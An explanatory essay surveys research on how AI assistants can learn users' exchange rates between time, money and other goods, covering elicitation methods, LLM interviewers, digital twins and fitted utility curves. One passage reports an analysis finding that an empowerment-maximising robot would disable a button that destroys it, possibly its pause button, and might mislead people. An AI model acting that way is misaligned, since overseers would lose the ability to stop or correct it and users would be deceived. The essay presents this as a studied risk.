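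The measure used with the Lunar Lander players doesn't scale well, so Myers, Ellis and colleagues developed a method for more complicated settings in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). On grids with five or more blocks, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while theirs did much better. They also tried it in the cooking game Overcooked, where the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen, the cook scored 91 points with their assistant, 69 with a random one and 39 with one that inferred the cook's aims. They didn't test the method with real people.

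They also proved that, under certain assumptions, empowerment sets a lower bound on how well people do on average. One assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which isn't true of real goals. A woman at the city office wants her document and doesn't care about the thousands of other things she could do in the building. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a more serious example. A couple who have a child can go to far fewer places on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one.

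*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures a person's power by the goals she could achieve, rather than the situations she could reach. The robot it describes doesn't try to learn which goals she has. It squares the probability that she would achieve each possible goal if she tried, then adds up the squares. A choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 + 1 = 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, scores 4 × (½)² = 1. The robot therefore favors giving people reliable options.

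The score also accounts for people choosing badly. Suppose the user is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option. By the score's formula, the best menu for her has 19 options. With 100 options, she would pick the one she wants only 17% of the time. More options therefore don't always help, and a question that offers "any of these 100 services" may get a careless answer.

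In a small simulation, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way so that the person could pass, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other situations gave some worrying results. The robot would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because it couldn't help anyone afterwards. If it rated its own help highly enough, it might disable its pause button too. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if that increased their power overall. A later paper on the same approach, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), still lists these possibilities. An assistant that spends $9 according to a user's stated rate has much less reason to resist being switched off, because it isn't trying to protect the user's long-term power.

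Helping one person can also reduce another's options, as when an assistant books all the best meeting rooms for its user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on 400 small grids with a user, an assistant and a bystander. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one that increased the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The worst results came when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Counting the bystander's empowerment equally with the user's helped many bystanders, but the user then achieved fewer goals.

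Gift questions have the same problem, because a user's exchange rate doesn't account for the people behind her in the queue. An assistant can use her rate to decide what a service is worth to her, but it needs another rule for what it may do to those people.

Empowerment doesn't remove the need for an exchange rate either. An empowerment assistant deciding about the express service would have to compare what the user could do with $9 to what she could do with half an hour. The result would depend on which outcomes its designers counted as different. If they counted every sandwich she could buy as a separate outcome, the money would look very valuable. Asking her what the half-hour is worth leaves that judgement to her.

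### Things people refuse to price

Some trades offend people. If an assistant asked a user how much money would be as good as an afternoon with her dying father, she might refuse to answer and trust the assistant less. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a trade between something sacred and something ordinary, such as money, a *taboo trade-off*.

A common reply is that people put a price on such things whenever they make a choice. The user goes to work on Thursday for $160 when she could have asked for the day off and visited her father. By this reasoning, a visit that day is worth less than $160 to her, even if she would never say so.

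Her choice is some evidence of what she values, but it doesn't establish a price for a visit. She may go to work because she is afraid of losing her job, because her father needs to rest, or because she can visit him on Friday. Even if she did give up a visit for $160 of pay, she might not accept $200 from a stranger to cancel one. Her father would understand that she had to work, but he might be very hurt if she took the stranger's money. An assistant that used $160 as a general price for visits would be applying it to trades she sees as completely different.

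The reply is more convincing when she can't avoid the trade. If she has $300 to spend on her father's care this month, whatever she spends on a nurse can't go toward a better mattress, so she has to compare the two. A gift question can help without asking her to sell anything. The assistant could ask, "If you had another $100 for his care, what would you spend it on?" Both uses are for her father, so the question is unlikely to offend her. From her answer, the assistant can learn how to spend the next $100 without putting a price on his comfort.

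A person may also be unable to compare two things even though neither is sacred. Suppose she can't decide between a job near her mother and a more interesting job in another city. If the jobs were equal to her, an extra $100 a year for one of them should make her prefer that one. If she still can't decide, they probably aren't equal, and the assistant shouldn't give them the same utility. Philosophers use this test, the *small-improvement argument*, to argue that some values are incommensurable. But she might just be unsure how much she would like each job, and visiting both cities could then help her decide.

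*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that learning a single score for everything suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. For other cases it suggests alternatives, such as utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. An assistant that used ranges would prefer one option to another only if the first option's whole range was above the second's. It could still buy the express service for a user who valued the half-hour at between $12 and $20, because the fee is $9. The ranges for the two jobs would overlap, so it should leave that choice to her.

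## How should the question be put, and can an AI system predict the answer?

The assistant can ask about the half-hour on Thursday in several ways, and the user may give a different figure for each. Economists commonly use four formats, which differ in how much effort they take and how much reason they give her to answer carefully.

### Open questions, price lists and paired choices

With an *open question*, she comes up with the figure herself: "How much money would be as good to you as getting out of the city office half an hour earlier on Thursday?" The question is quick to read but hard to answer, because few people have a price for half an hour in mind. Many will give a round number, and the rounding can cause a mistake. If her real figure is $8 and she says $10, the assistant values her time at $20 an hour instead of $16 and wrongly pays for the express service.

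A *price list* offers her several amounts: "For each of these sums, would you rather have the money or the free half-hour? $3, $6, $9, $12, $15." Suppose she prefers the half-hour up to $9 and the money from $12. She then values the half-hour at between $9 and $12, or $18 to $24 an hour, so the express service is worth its price. She has to make five judgements, but each is easier than inventing a number. If she switches back and forth between the money and the half-hour, the assistant learns that she isn't reading carefully. But the list itself suggests an answer, because someone who is unsure may switch near the middle, which is $9 on this list but would be $30 on a list that ran from $10 to $50.

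A *paired choice* offers her two options: "Would you rather have $9 or the free half-hour on Thursday?" This is the easiest question to answer, and it is almost the same as the decision the assistant has to make. But it shows only whether she values the half-hour at more or less than $9. To find her figure, the assistant could keep halving the range. Starting with $0 to $32, it would ask about $16, then $8 or $24, and so on, and five choices would narrow the range to $1.

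A single mistaken answer can make this method miss the right value. If the half-hour is worth $12 to her but she picks it over $16 by mistake, every later question will be about sums above $16, so the assistant will never get back to $12. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) measured how often people contradict themselves in paired choices. They asked a broadly representative sample of Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that people answered as if at random about 30% of the time, so about 15% of their answers were wrong. At that rate, the chance of getting five right answers in a row is only 44%.

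Choosing between $16 and half an hour is much easier than choosing between two life stories, which took people a median of 2.2 minutes. Mistakes should also be most common when she values the two options almost equally, and those mistakes do little harm. But even if only 5% of her answers were wrong, there would be a 23% chance of at least one mistake in five answers. The assistant should therefore repeat an early question before relying on the result. It should also swap the order of the options, since people's choices between the life stories depended partly on which story they saw first.

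### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that gives people a reason to state what something is really worth to them. The assistant could say: "Here is $20. Tell me the most you would pay out of it to skip the queue. I will then draw a price from $1 to $20 at random. If the price is no higher than your figure, you pay it and skip the queue. If it is higher, you keep the $20 and queue."

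Her figure determines whether she buys, but not the price she pays. Suppose skipping the queue is really worth $12 to her, and each whole-dollar price is equally likely.

| Figure she gives | Prices at which she buys | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | $1 to $8 | $3.00 |
| $12 | $1 to $12 | $3.30 |
| $15 | $1 to $15 | $3.00 |

If she says $8, she misses the chance to buy at $9, $10 or $11, when she would have gained $3, $2 or $1. If she says $15, she may have to pay $13, $14 or $15 for something worth $12 to her. No figure does better than $12. (She would do equally well with $11, because buying at exactly $12 gains her nothing.)

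The incentive is weak, though, because giving a figure that is $4 too low costs her only 30 cents on average. She also has to understand the rules. Someone used to haggling may start low, expecting the assistant to make a counter-offer.

The procedure rewards honesty only if the $20 and the draw are real. If the assistant asks her to imagine them, she loses nothing by giving any figure she likes. The express service always costs $9, so if a real draw sets the price at $4, someone else has to pay the other $5. The procedure suits a researcher testing whether an assistant's simpler questions work, but it is too elaborate for deciding whether to skip one queue.

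### When the formats disagree

The format may be one reason the two American surveys about extra money got such different answers. One let people say first that a gift would change nothing, while the other had them fill in a table.

The format of a question can also reverse the order of a person's preferences. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A common explanation is that people focus more on the sums of money when they have to state a price.

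If a user's answers disagree, the assistant should give most weight to the one whose format is closest to the real decision. Suppose she answers an open question by saying the half-hour is worth $5, but also says she would choose it over $9. The assistant could point out the conflict and ask which answer she stands by. If it has time for only one question, it should ask her to choose between the half-hour and its actual price.

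### Remedies for hypothetical bias

One remedy is to warn people about the bias before they answer, for example by saying, "People often say they would pay more than they really do. Please answer as if the $9 were leaving your account today." Economists call this *cheap talk*. In 1999 Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor reported that a long warning brought hypothetical votes on giving money to public causes roughly into line with real votes. John List later found that a warning in sports card auctions worked on ordinary collectors but not on experienced dealers. So a warning may help most with things the user rarely buys. It could make her figure too low if she was already answering accurately, and it is the wrong correction for plans to spend a windfall.

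Another remedy is to act on one answer, chosen at random. The assistant could ask the user about ten small services and tell her beforehand that it will do this. She then has a reason to answer each question as if it were real, but she pays for at most one service. This doesn't fix everything, since Chapman and colleagues made some choices count in their lottery surveys and still found a gap between buying and selling prices.

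An assistant can often take the simpler option of asking about a real choice, because it is usually asking about a decision it is about to make. If it says, "I'll book the express service for $9 if you would rather have the half-hour," the user's answer determines whether she spends the $9. The remedies matter more when the assistant is collecting rates in advance.

The assistant could also buy the express service once, then ask her afterwards what skipping the queue was worth. Experience could greatly change how people value gifts of time, since far fewer of the Belgian staff found extra time to relax than had hoped to. After a trial, she would know whether she really gets to relax. But a single trial might fall on an unusually quiet day, and after spending $9 she may want to believe it was worth it.

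### Language models as interviewers

A language model can word these questions for each user and follow up on her answers. Two early systems, GATE (2023) and OPEN (2024), established the approach. In GATE, a model generates open-ended questions, then uses the transcript of the user's answers to make decisions. OPEN added a Bayesian method for inferring a person's preferences.

Later tests show that models often ask too few questions. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) sets up a simulated kitchen in which a model prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or iced tea. Another language model plays the user and answers questions. There are 16 users, and on average between five and six preferences apply to each task. The table shows the results for users not in the training data.

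| Model | Questions asked | Preferences met |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| Asks when it chooses to | 2.3 | 34.3% |
| Trained to ask | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Asks before every action | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| Already knows the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

More questions led to better breakfasts, but each extra question helped less. The model that asked before every action wasted questions on things it could have checked, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. Even the model that was given all the preferences failed to meet a third of them, partly because it left out steps such as buttering the toast. An assistant can therefore ask good questions and still act badly on the answers. All of these models were versions of Llama 3.1, which is now old, so current models may score much higher.

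To train a model to ask questions, Patel and colleagues used a second model that had access to the user's preferences. Whenever the two models chose different actions, the first wrote a question that might have helped it. If the second model put almonds on the cereal, for example, the question might be about toppings. The researchers kept the question if it made the first model more likely to choose the second model's action. When they trained the first model only to copy the second model's actions, without any questions, it met 16.5% of preferences. That was worse than the untrained model that never asked questions, perhaps because the trained model had learned to imitate decisions without the information behind them.

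Unlike the simulated users, a real user would mind answering 22 questions. Suppose each question takes her 20 seconds and she values her time at $24 an hour. Answering all 22 would use about $2.90 of her time. Paying $9 to skip a half-hour queue would save her $12 of time, a gain of $3, so an assistant that interviewed her at this length about one queue would use up nearly all of that gain.

An AI system can save the user effort by reusing her answers in later decisions. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that turns a short conversation with the user into a list of written rules. CLIPR looks at examples of the tasks ahead, works out which preferences would affect them, and asks only about those. If its decisions later get unexpectedly worse, it can ask the user again, but it changes a rule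 only if the new version does at least as well on its past decisions.

Tests of CLIPR used four language models and simulated users. CLIPR picked the option the user preferred in 83% of kitchen tasks, compared with 64% for GATE. The scores were 48% and 34% for tidying tasks, and 67% and 60% for fetching tasks. In a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, both systems asked up to five questions about kitchen preferences. CLIPR was then right 84% of the time and GATE 70% in situations like those the systems had prepared for. In less familiar situations, the scores were 87% and 85%, too close to show a clear advantage. Nearly all the participants agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately.

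For the queue, such a rule might be "Pay to skip a queue if it costs less than $24 per hour saved." The user can read the rule and correct it, and a different language model can apply it. Hyk and Saisubramanian found that many rules learned with one model worked with others, though how well depended on the models and the task. But CLIPR relies on preferences staying the same while it is in use, and the Lyft experiments suggest that the value of an hour changes even within a day. The queue rule might therefore need separate rates for rush hour and the early afternoon.

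Neither study asked users to put a price on anything, so neither tested whether a model can interview people well about exchange rates between resources. The studies show that models can find out whether someone likes cold drinks, which is an easier question than what half an hour is worth to them.

### Predicting a choice without asking

If a model could predict the user's answer, she wouldn't have to give one. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested this with their pairs of life stories, which varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and other details. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs as the human respondents and told it to answer as an adult American. The results hadn't been published yet, so the model couldn't have copied them from its training data.

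The table compares how often different predictors would match a person's choice. The figures for perfect knowledge are based on the researchers' estimates that people answer at random about 30% of the time and that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer the same story. The other figures are based on correlations the researchers measured.

| Predictor | Matches the person's choice |
|---|---|
| Another respondent | 61% |
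| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| Perfect knowledge of what most people prefer | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of what this person prefers | 85% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another human's choice did. Its accuracy came close to 71%, the highest any predictor could reach if it made the same predictions for everyone. To exceed that, it would need to know how each person differs from the majority.

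The researchers tried to give the model that knowledge by telling it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then adding answers to eight questions about attitudes, including one about working extra for more pay. The model's choices changed, but they didn't match the respondents' choices much better. With the attitudes included, the correlation between the model's choices and the respondents' rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first.

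The model did better on averages. The researchers estimated how much income each of the 28 basic life stories was worth to people, and the values from GPT-5.4's direct answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the human values. Its exchange rates for particular things were less accurate. With direct answers, its value for a longer life was 44% higher than the human estimate and its value for avoiding hardship at work was 32% lower, though the human estimates were so uncertain that the real differences might be zero. When the model reasoned first, its value for a longer life was 126% too high and its value for avoiding hardship was 75% too high, even though it predicted choices slightly better than when it answered directly.

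A model that predicts a user's choices well can still get the exchange rate between her time and money wrong. If an hour is worth $14 to her and the model overestimates it by 44%, the assistant will value it at about $20 and may pay for an express service that she wouldn't think is worth the price.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a model built to answer new questions as a particular person would, using what that person has said before. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset for building such twins, with answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other traits. In its first tests, twins predicted held-back answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when asked again.

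Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins'. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale's range. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the accuracy was 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

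| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of answers about a person barely improved accuracy over knowing nothing about them. The correlation did improve, but only to 0.20, which is too low for an assistant to learn much about its user. The twins weren't especially good at predicting averages either. Across the 164 outcomes, their average answer differed from people's average answer by 0.35 standard deviations, which is about as accurate as averaging ten people's answers.

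A model can be accurate overall and still fail at what matters most to an assistant, which is distinguishing between users. Suppose half of all users value an hour at $14 and the other half at $22. A model that predicts $18 for everyone gets the average exactly right and is never more than $4 off. But its predictions don't distinguish the users who should pay $18 to avoid an hour in a queue from those who shouldn't.

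Later work points to the same difficulty. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark, Psych-201, on which giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tries to make twins more specific by learning which of a person's earlier answers matter for each new question. An assistant might do better than these twins because it can use more relevant evidence. If the user said last month that she would pay $12 to save half an hour at the bank, that statement is probably more useful for predicting her answer about the city office than hundreds of answers about her personality. None of these studies tested a prediction like that.

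For now, a model's prediction is more useful for planning a question than for replacing it. If the model predicts a rate of about $20 an hour, the assistant can use $10 for the half-hour in its first question instead of $100.

### The model's own exchange rate

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, measured the rates at which six language models trade a user's convenience for money when they don't know the user's own rates. They told each model to make decisions for a user who had arrived at an appointment and could get a refund for waiting longer. By varying the refund, they found the amount at which the model was as likely to accept as to refuse.

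The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The imaginary user had nothing else to do that day, so a low price isn't necessarily unreasonable. But the fifty-fold difference between models can't come from the user, because all six models had the same description of the user.

The prices also depended on the wording and language of the request. GPT-4o's price for the hour was €5.32 when the request described a user in the third person, but €2.49 when the user made the request directly. Claude's price was €11.09 in English and €29.99 in Dutch. If Claude used these prices to decide whether to buy the express service, a user who wrote in English would queue and a user who wrote in Dutch would pay, even if they valued their time equally. Some answers made no sense however much the user valued their time, such as refusing €1,000 for waiting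 zero minutes. Asking the models to reason first removed many of these refusals, but it also changed the prices.

These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a model that always valued an hour at €11 would still be wrong for most users, and the error might be harder to notice because the model's decisions wouldn't look strange. A user might never learn why she was spending a little more time in queues than she wanted to.

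Asking for her rate reduces this risk only if the model then uses it. Developers can check by giving an assistant the same errand with different stated rates. If the express service costs $18 per hour saved, the assistant should queue for a user whose rate is $10 and pay for one whose rate is $30, whether the conversation is in English or Dutch. If it makes the same choice for both users, it is ignoring their stated rates. A safer design would store the rate as a number, use ordinary code to compare it with the price, and show the user the result: "I paid $9 because you said half an hour was worth $12 to you."

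### Real gifts to AI systems

One suggestion is to give the AI system itself money with no conditions and see what it buys, which might reveal aims of its own. This works only if the system believes that the gift is real and that nobody will punish it for its choices. If it suspects a test, it may give the money to charity to make a good impression, whatever its aims.

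## What does a known exchange rate leave uncertain?

If a user would pay $50 for a three-hour cleaning visit but not $60, an hour is worth between $16.67 and $20 to her. When an assistant is deciding whether to book her a taxi that would get her home 30 minutes sooner than the bus, that range is enough to decide unless the taxi costs between $8.33 and $10 more than the bus. The range is much less helpful for large sums, other times of day or other kinds of good.

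### Prices near the rate

The assistant can narrow the user's rate to a small range only if she has accepted one price and refused another close to it. Suppose that, before asking her anything, the assistant considers every rate from $5 to $50 an hour equally likely. If she says only that she would pay $50 for the visit, every rate from $16.67 to $50 is still equally likely, and the average is $33.33. Her refusal to pay $60 rules out every rate above $20, which leaves the rates from $16.67 to $20 equally likely, with an average of $18.33.

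Once the assistant's beliefs are this narrow, it is unsure only about rides priced near what half an hour is worth to her, which is between $8.33 and $10. A $5 ride leaves her at least $3.33 better off, and a $15 ride leaves her at least $5 worse off. A $9 ride is worth its price only if her rate is above $18 an hour, which has a 60% chance of being true. Even so, she loses at most $0.67 if the assistant wrongly books the $9 ride, and misses a gain of at most $1 if it wrongly skips it.

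### Noisy answers

These figures assume that she never makes a mistake. A *logistic choice rule*, the two-option form of the rule in Jern and colleagues' model, allows for mistakes. If her rate is *r* dollars an hour, the chance that she accepts a visit at price *p* might be

1 / (1 + exp(−(3*r* − *p*) / 3)).

The 3 in 3*r* is the number of hours the visit saves, and the 3 at the end is the size of the noise in dollars. She says yes half the time if the visit is worth exactly its price to her, 73% of the time if it is worth $3 more, and 97% of the time if it is worth $10 more.

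With the same two answers, the average rate is still $18.33, but the posterior now spreads beyond the original range. Her rate has a 61% chance of being between $16.67 and $20, and a 90% chance of being between about $15 and $21.70.

She might also answer without reading the question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in language models by adding *lapses*, which are random choices, to the same kind of logistic rule. The last column below assumes that 5% of the user's answers are lapses.

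| Price of the ride | Chance it is worth buying, exact answers | With logistic noise | With noise and lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| $9 | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| $15 | 0% | Under 0.1% | 11% |

Careless answers matter most for the rides where her choice seemed certain. If her refusal at $60 was careless, her rate could be anything up to $50, and the assistant initially considered $40 as likely as $18. The assistant still shouldn't book the $15 ride, but it should no longer be sure that she would turn it down. Asking her about $60 again would remove most of this doubt.

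### Is the $9 ride worth a question?

The assistant could ask her whether she would pay $9 for the ride. Assume again that her answers are exact. If the assistant books the ride without asking, she pays $9 for half an hour worth $9.17 on average, a gain of $0.17. If it knew her rate, it would book the ride only when the rate was above $18. That happens 60% of the time, with an average gain of $0.50, so her average gain over all cases would be 0.6 × $0.50 = $0.30. An answer is therefore worth $0.30 − $0.17 = $0.13.

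If she takes 30 seconds to read and answer, the question uses about $0.15 of her time. That is more than the answer is worth for one ride, so the assistant should book without asking. If she makes the same trip every week, one answer will be worth $0.27 by the second ride, which makes the question worth asking.

The same calculation shows why it was sensible to ask about the cleaning. If every rate from $5 to $50 an hour was equally likely, knowing her rate would have been worth $0.94 for this one ride, which is more than the roughly $0.23 that 30 seconds of her time would have cost.

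Under the logistic rule, which allows for noise in her answers, her rate might be further from $18, so the assistant has more to learn by asking about the ride. Her answer is worth about $0.23 even if it is as noisy as her answers about the cleaning, so the assistant should ask. It should stay silent only if it can trust her earlier answers.

This calculation is an example of the *expected value of information*. The assistant works out the value of its best decision after each answer the user might give. It averages these values, weighting each by the probability of that answer, then subtracts the value of its best decision now. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed choosing questions about people's utilities this way.

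Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, applied the method to a thermostat that asks a kind of matching question about what saving on electricity would make one degree of extra warmth for an hour acceptable. Each hour, the system compared the likely results of its two best actions and asked about the difference only if the expected value of the answer outweighed the burden of asking. They tested it on simulated residents over 1,000 hours, using temperature data from Austin, Texas.

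| Strategy | Average total benefit, less the cost of questions |
|---|---|
| Never heats, cools or asks | $514 |
| Asks every hour | $664 |
| Asks 200 questions, then stops | $861 |
| Asks only when the answer is worth it | $892 |
| Already knows the preferences | $1,248 |

The selective system asked about 180 questions and controlled the temperature almost as well as the system that asked every hour. The bother to residents was valued at $58, compared with $348 for the hourly system. The selective system's total advantage over the one that stopped after 200 questions was small, but it was larger when the calculation gave more weight to early benefits, because the selective system spread its questions out. The residents' preferences and the dollar value of bothering them were assumed, so the experiment shows that the method works if those assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how much real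 people would mind being asked.

### Larger amounts, other times, other goods

Her answers concern about $55 and three hours of cleaning. The further a decision is from that trade, the less they help.

A known exchange rate may not hold for larger amounts. Suppose a visit is worth at most $55 to her, she has $1,000, and her utility from money is logarithmic. Even if each of ten visits added as much utility as the first, she would give up at most 5.5% of her remaining money for each, which comes to $432 in total, or $14.40 an hour. Multiplying $55 by ten would overestimate this by $118. She probably also has less use for the thirtieth free hour than the third, which would lower the figure further.

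The circumstances in which an exchange rate was learned may also differ from those in which it is used. Perrault and Boutilier assumed that people find it harder to answer questions about conditions unlike those they have recently experienced, such as summer temperatures in winter, and answer them less accurately. Their system represents preferences with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which evidence about one situation counts most in similar situations.

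Knowing a user's rate for one time can still leave her rate for another uncertain. As a simplified example, suppose the cleaning answers apply to Thursday mornings, and the assistant needs to estimate her rate for Saturday nights. Treat both rates as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $13 before she answers, which matches the even spread from $5 to $50. Her answers reduce the standard deviation for Thursday morning to about $1. If the two rates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation for Saturday night falls only to about $6. If the correlation is 0.5, it falls only to about $11, so the assistant has learned very little about her Saturday rate.

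In the thermostat experiment, switching from winter to summer reduced the quality of the systems' decisions by about 17% on average. The selective system responded by asking more questions. It didn't do so again when winter returned, because it had already learned the winter preferences. The systems that had used up their questions in winter did badly in summer because they couldn't update.

Finally, a known rate may not apply to a different kind of good. Her rate for time doesn't by itself show what she would pay for a flu vaccination. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that an AI system can often predict such values from the other values they serve. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten health, which nearly everyone values.

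In his formula, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the value of any change it makes to the chances of other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose avoiding flu this winter is worth $200 to the user, and she believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't care about the injection itself, the vaccination is worth 0.06 × $200 = $12 to her. If it is free but takes half an hour, which is worth about $9.17 to her, the assistant should suggest that she go.

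This prediction depends on her beliefs as well as her values. If she thinks vaccines don't work, she won't value the vaccination, however much she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should then serve the value she has or the one she would have with accurate beliefs. She might also be afraid of needles, which the assistant can't infer from her wish to stay healthy. The argument is persuasive about scorpions because almost any aim gives a person reason not to want them. It is weaker for an exchange rate, because the assistant needs to know how much she values something, and two people who both value their health may differ tenfold in what they would pay for it. The assistant can use such a prediction to choose its next question, but it shouldn't spend much of her money on the prediction alone.

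### Learning from accepted and refused trades

An assistant can also learn rates for several goods at once by watching which trades a person accepts. *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation* (Murthy, Karabag and Topcu, 2024) presents an algorithm for this, in which one side proposes small trades and the other accepts or refuses them. The proposer never learns the other side's utility function.

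The algorithm represents the responder's marginal utilities as an arrow, with one coordinate for each good. The direction of the arrow fixes all the exchange rates, and its length, like the scale of utility, doesn't matter. The algorithm narrows down the direction in stages:

1. It offers to give or take a little of one good at a time. Refusals show whether she wants more or less of each.
2. It draws a cone around the directions that are still possible.
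3. It proposes trades at right angles to the middle of the cone and to each other, so that each refusal rules out about half of the remaining directions.
4. After a round of refusals, it fits a narrower cone around what is left and repeats step 3.

If she accepts an offer, the trade goes ahead, and the algorithm proposes the same trade again, since she will probably still want it.

With *n* goods, a round in step 4 takes *n* − 1 refusals and shrinks the cone from an angle θ, measured from its centre line to its edge, to

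arcsin(sin θ × √(1 − 1/(2*n*))).

With three goods, the angle falls from 90° to 66° after two refusals and to 56° after four. The algorithm needs 40 refusals to guarantee an angle below 10°. The cone shrinks slowly partly because a refusal can be misleading. A user who wants only three more apples might refuse ten, so the algorithm keeps the cone wider than the refusals alone would require.

Murthy and colleagues proved that, if utilities change smoothly, enough refusals in a row mean either that the two sides want nearly the same things or that the responder already has nearly what she wants. Under further assumptions, no remaining trade could then benefit both sides by more than a small amount. In simulations of 500 random scenarios per setting, the algorithm generally needed fewer offers than random or greedy trading to reach a given total benefit. With enough offers, though, random trading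 sometimes achieved a higher total, and greedy trading gained more for the proposer.

In 145 online sessions, a person traded three kinds of fruit with a computer. Participants stated how much of each fruit they wanted and earned a bonus for getting close to it. The new algorithm completed an average of 10 trades per session, compared with 4 for greedy trading and 6 for random trading. But many of the trades people accepted lowered their own scores.

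| Changes the person and the computer wanted | New algorithm | Greedy trading | Random trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, so they competed | 67% | 94% | 92% |
| Partly similar | 32% | 55% | 43% |
| Mostly opposite | 31% | 23% | 11% |

Murthy and colleagues suggest that people may not have acted rationally, or that the scoring didn't reflect what they wanted. Either explanation is a problem for an assistant that treats every acceptance as proof of a gain. Someone might accept a poor offer because she is tired of refusing, or because she hopes the next one will be better. The assistant would then wrongly conclude that she likes an offer she only tolerated. It should give her an easy way to say "none of these" and treat a single acceptance as noisy evidence, like the answers about the cleaner.

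### Rates read from a fitted curve

A researcher can also fit a curve to many choices and calculate exchange rates that nobody has offered. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models to find out what the models themselves appear to value. Each model read pairs of short descriptions and chose which state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The outcomes included cash gifts, such as $10 or $500,000, as well as a kayak, a horse and a cut in world poverty. Each model was asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders.

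They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. To save questions, the procedure concentrated on pairs whose estimated utilities were close and which had come up least often. This resembles asking the user about a $9 ride instead of a $5 one.

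To estimate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity *N* of each good and fitted the curve *U* = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*. Two quantities trade evenly if their curves give them the same utility. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A later version of *Utility Engineering* reports a similar rate of ten Christians to one atheist.

The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive to errors in *b*. If two goods have the same slope *a*, the rate between them is exp((difference in *b*) / *a*). With a slope of 1, a difference of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.5 in that difference changes the rate by a factor of 1.65. With a slope of 0.5, the same error changes it by a factor of 2.7. One bar on the paper's chart of exchange rates between individuals' wellbeing, measured in years of healthy life, is labelled 6.4 × 10²¹.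 Eight billion people living 80 years each would have 6.4 × 10¹¹ years between them, so no possible trade could test that rate.

Critics objected that GPT-4o had only chosen between descriptions, and nobody had seen it give up ten lives for one. It may have thought it was choosing which piece of news it would rather hear. News that someone in a rich country nearly died of a rare disease might be worse than it looks, because it suggests an outbreak. When one critic reworded the options to make clear that saving one group meant the other would die, the differences between groups became much smaller.

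The paper's first author replied that economists often use forced choices, and that asking each question in both orders lets an indifferent model show up as indifferent. The curves fitted the data very well, and the researchers had left out the cases where the fit was poor. He also argued that stated preferences can be worrying even if nobody acts on them, as when a person says they hate people from a certain country. But he agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one to one.

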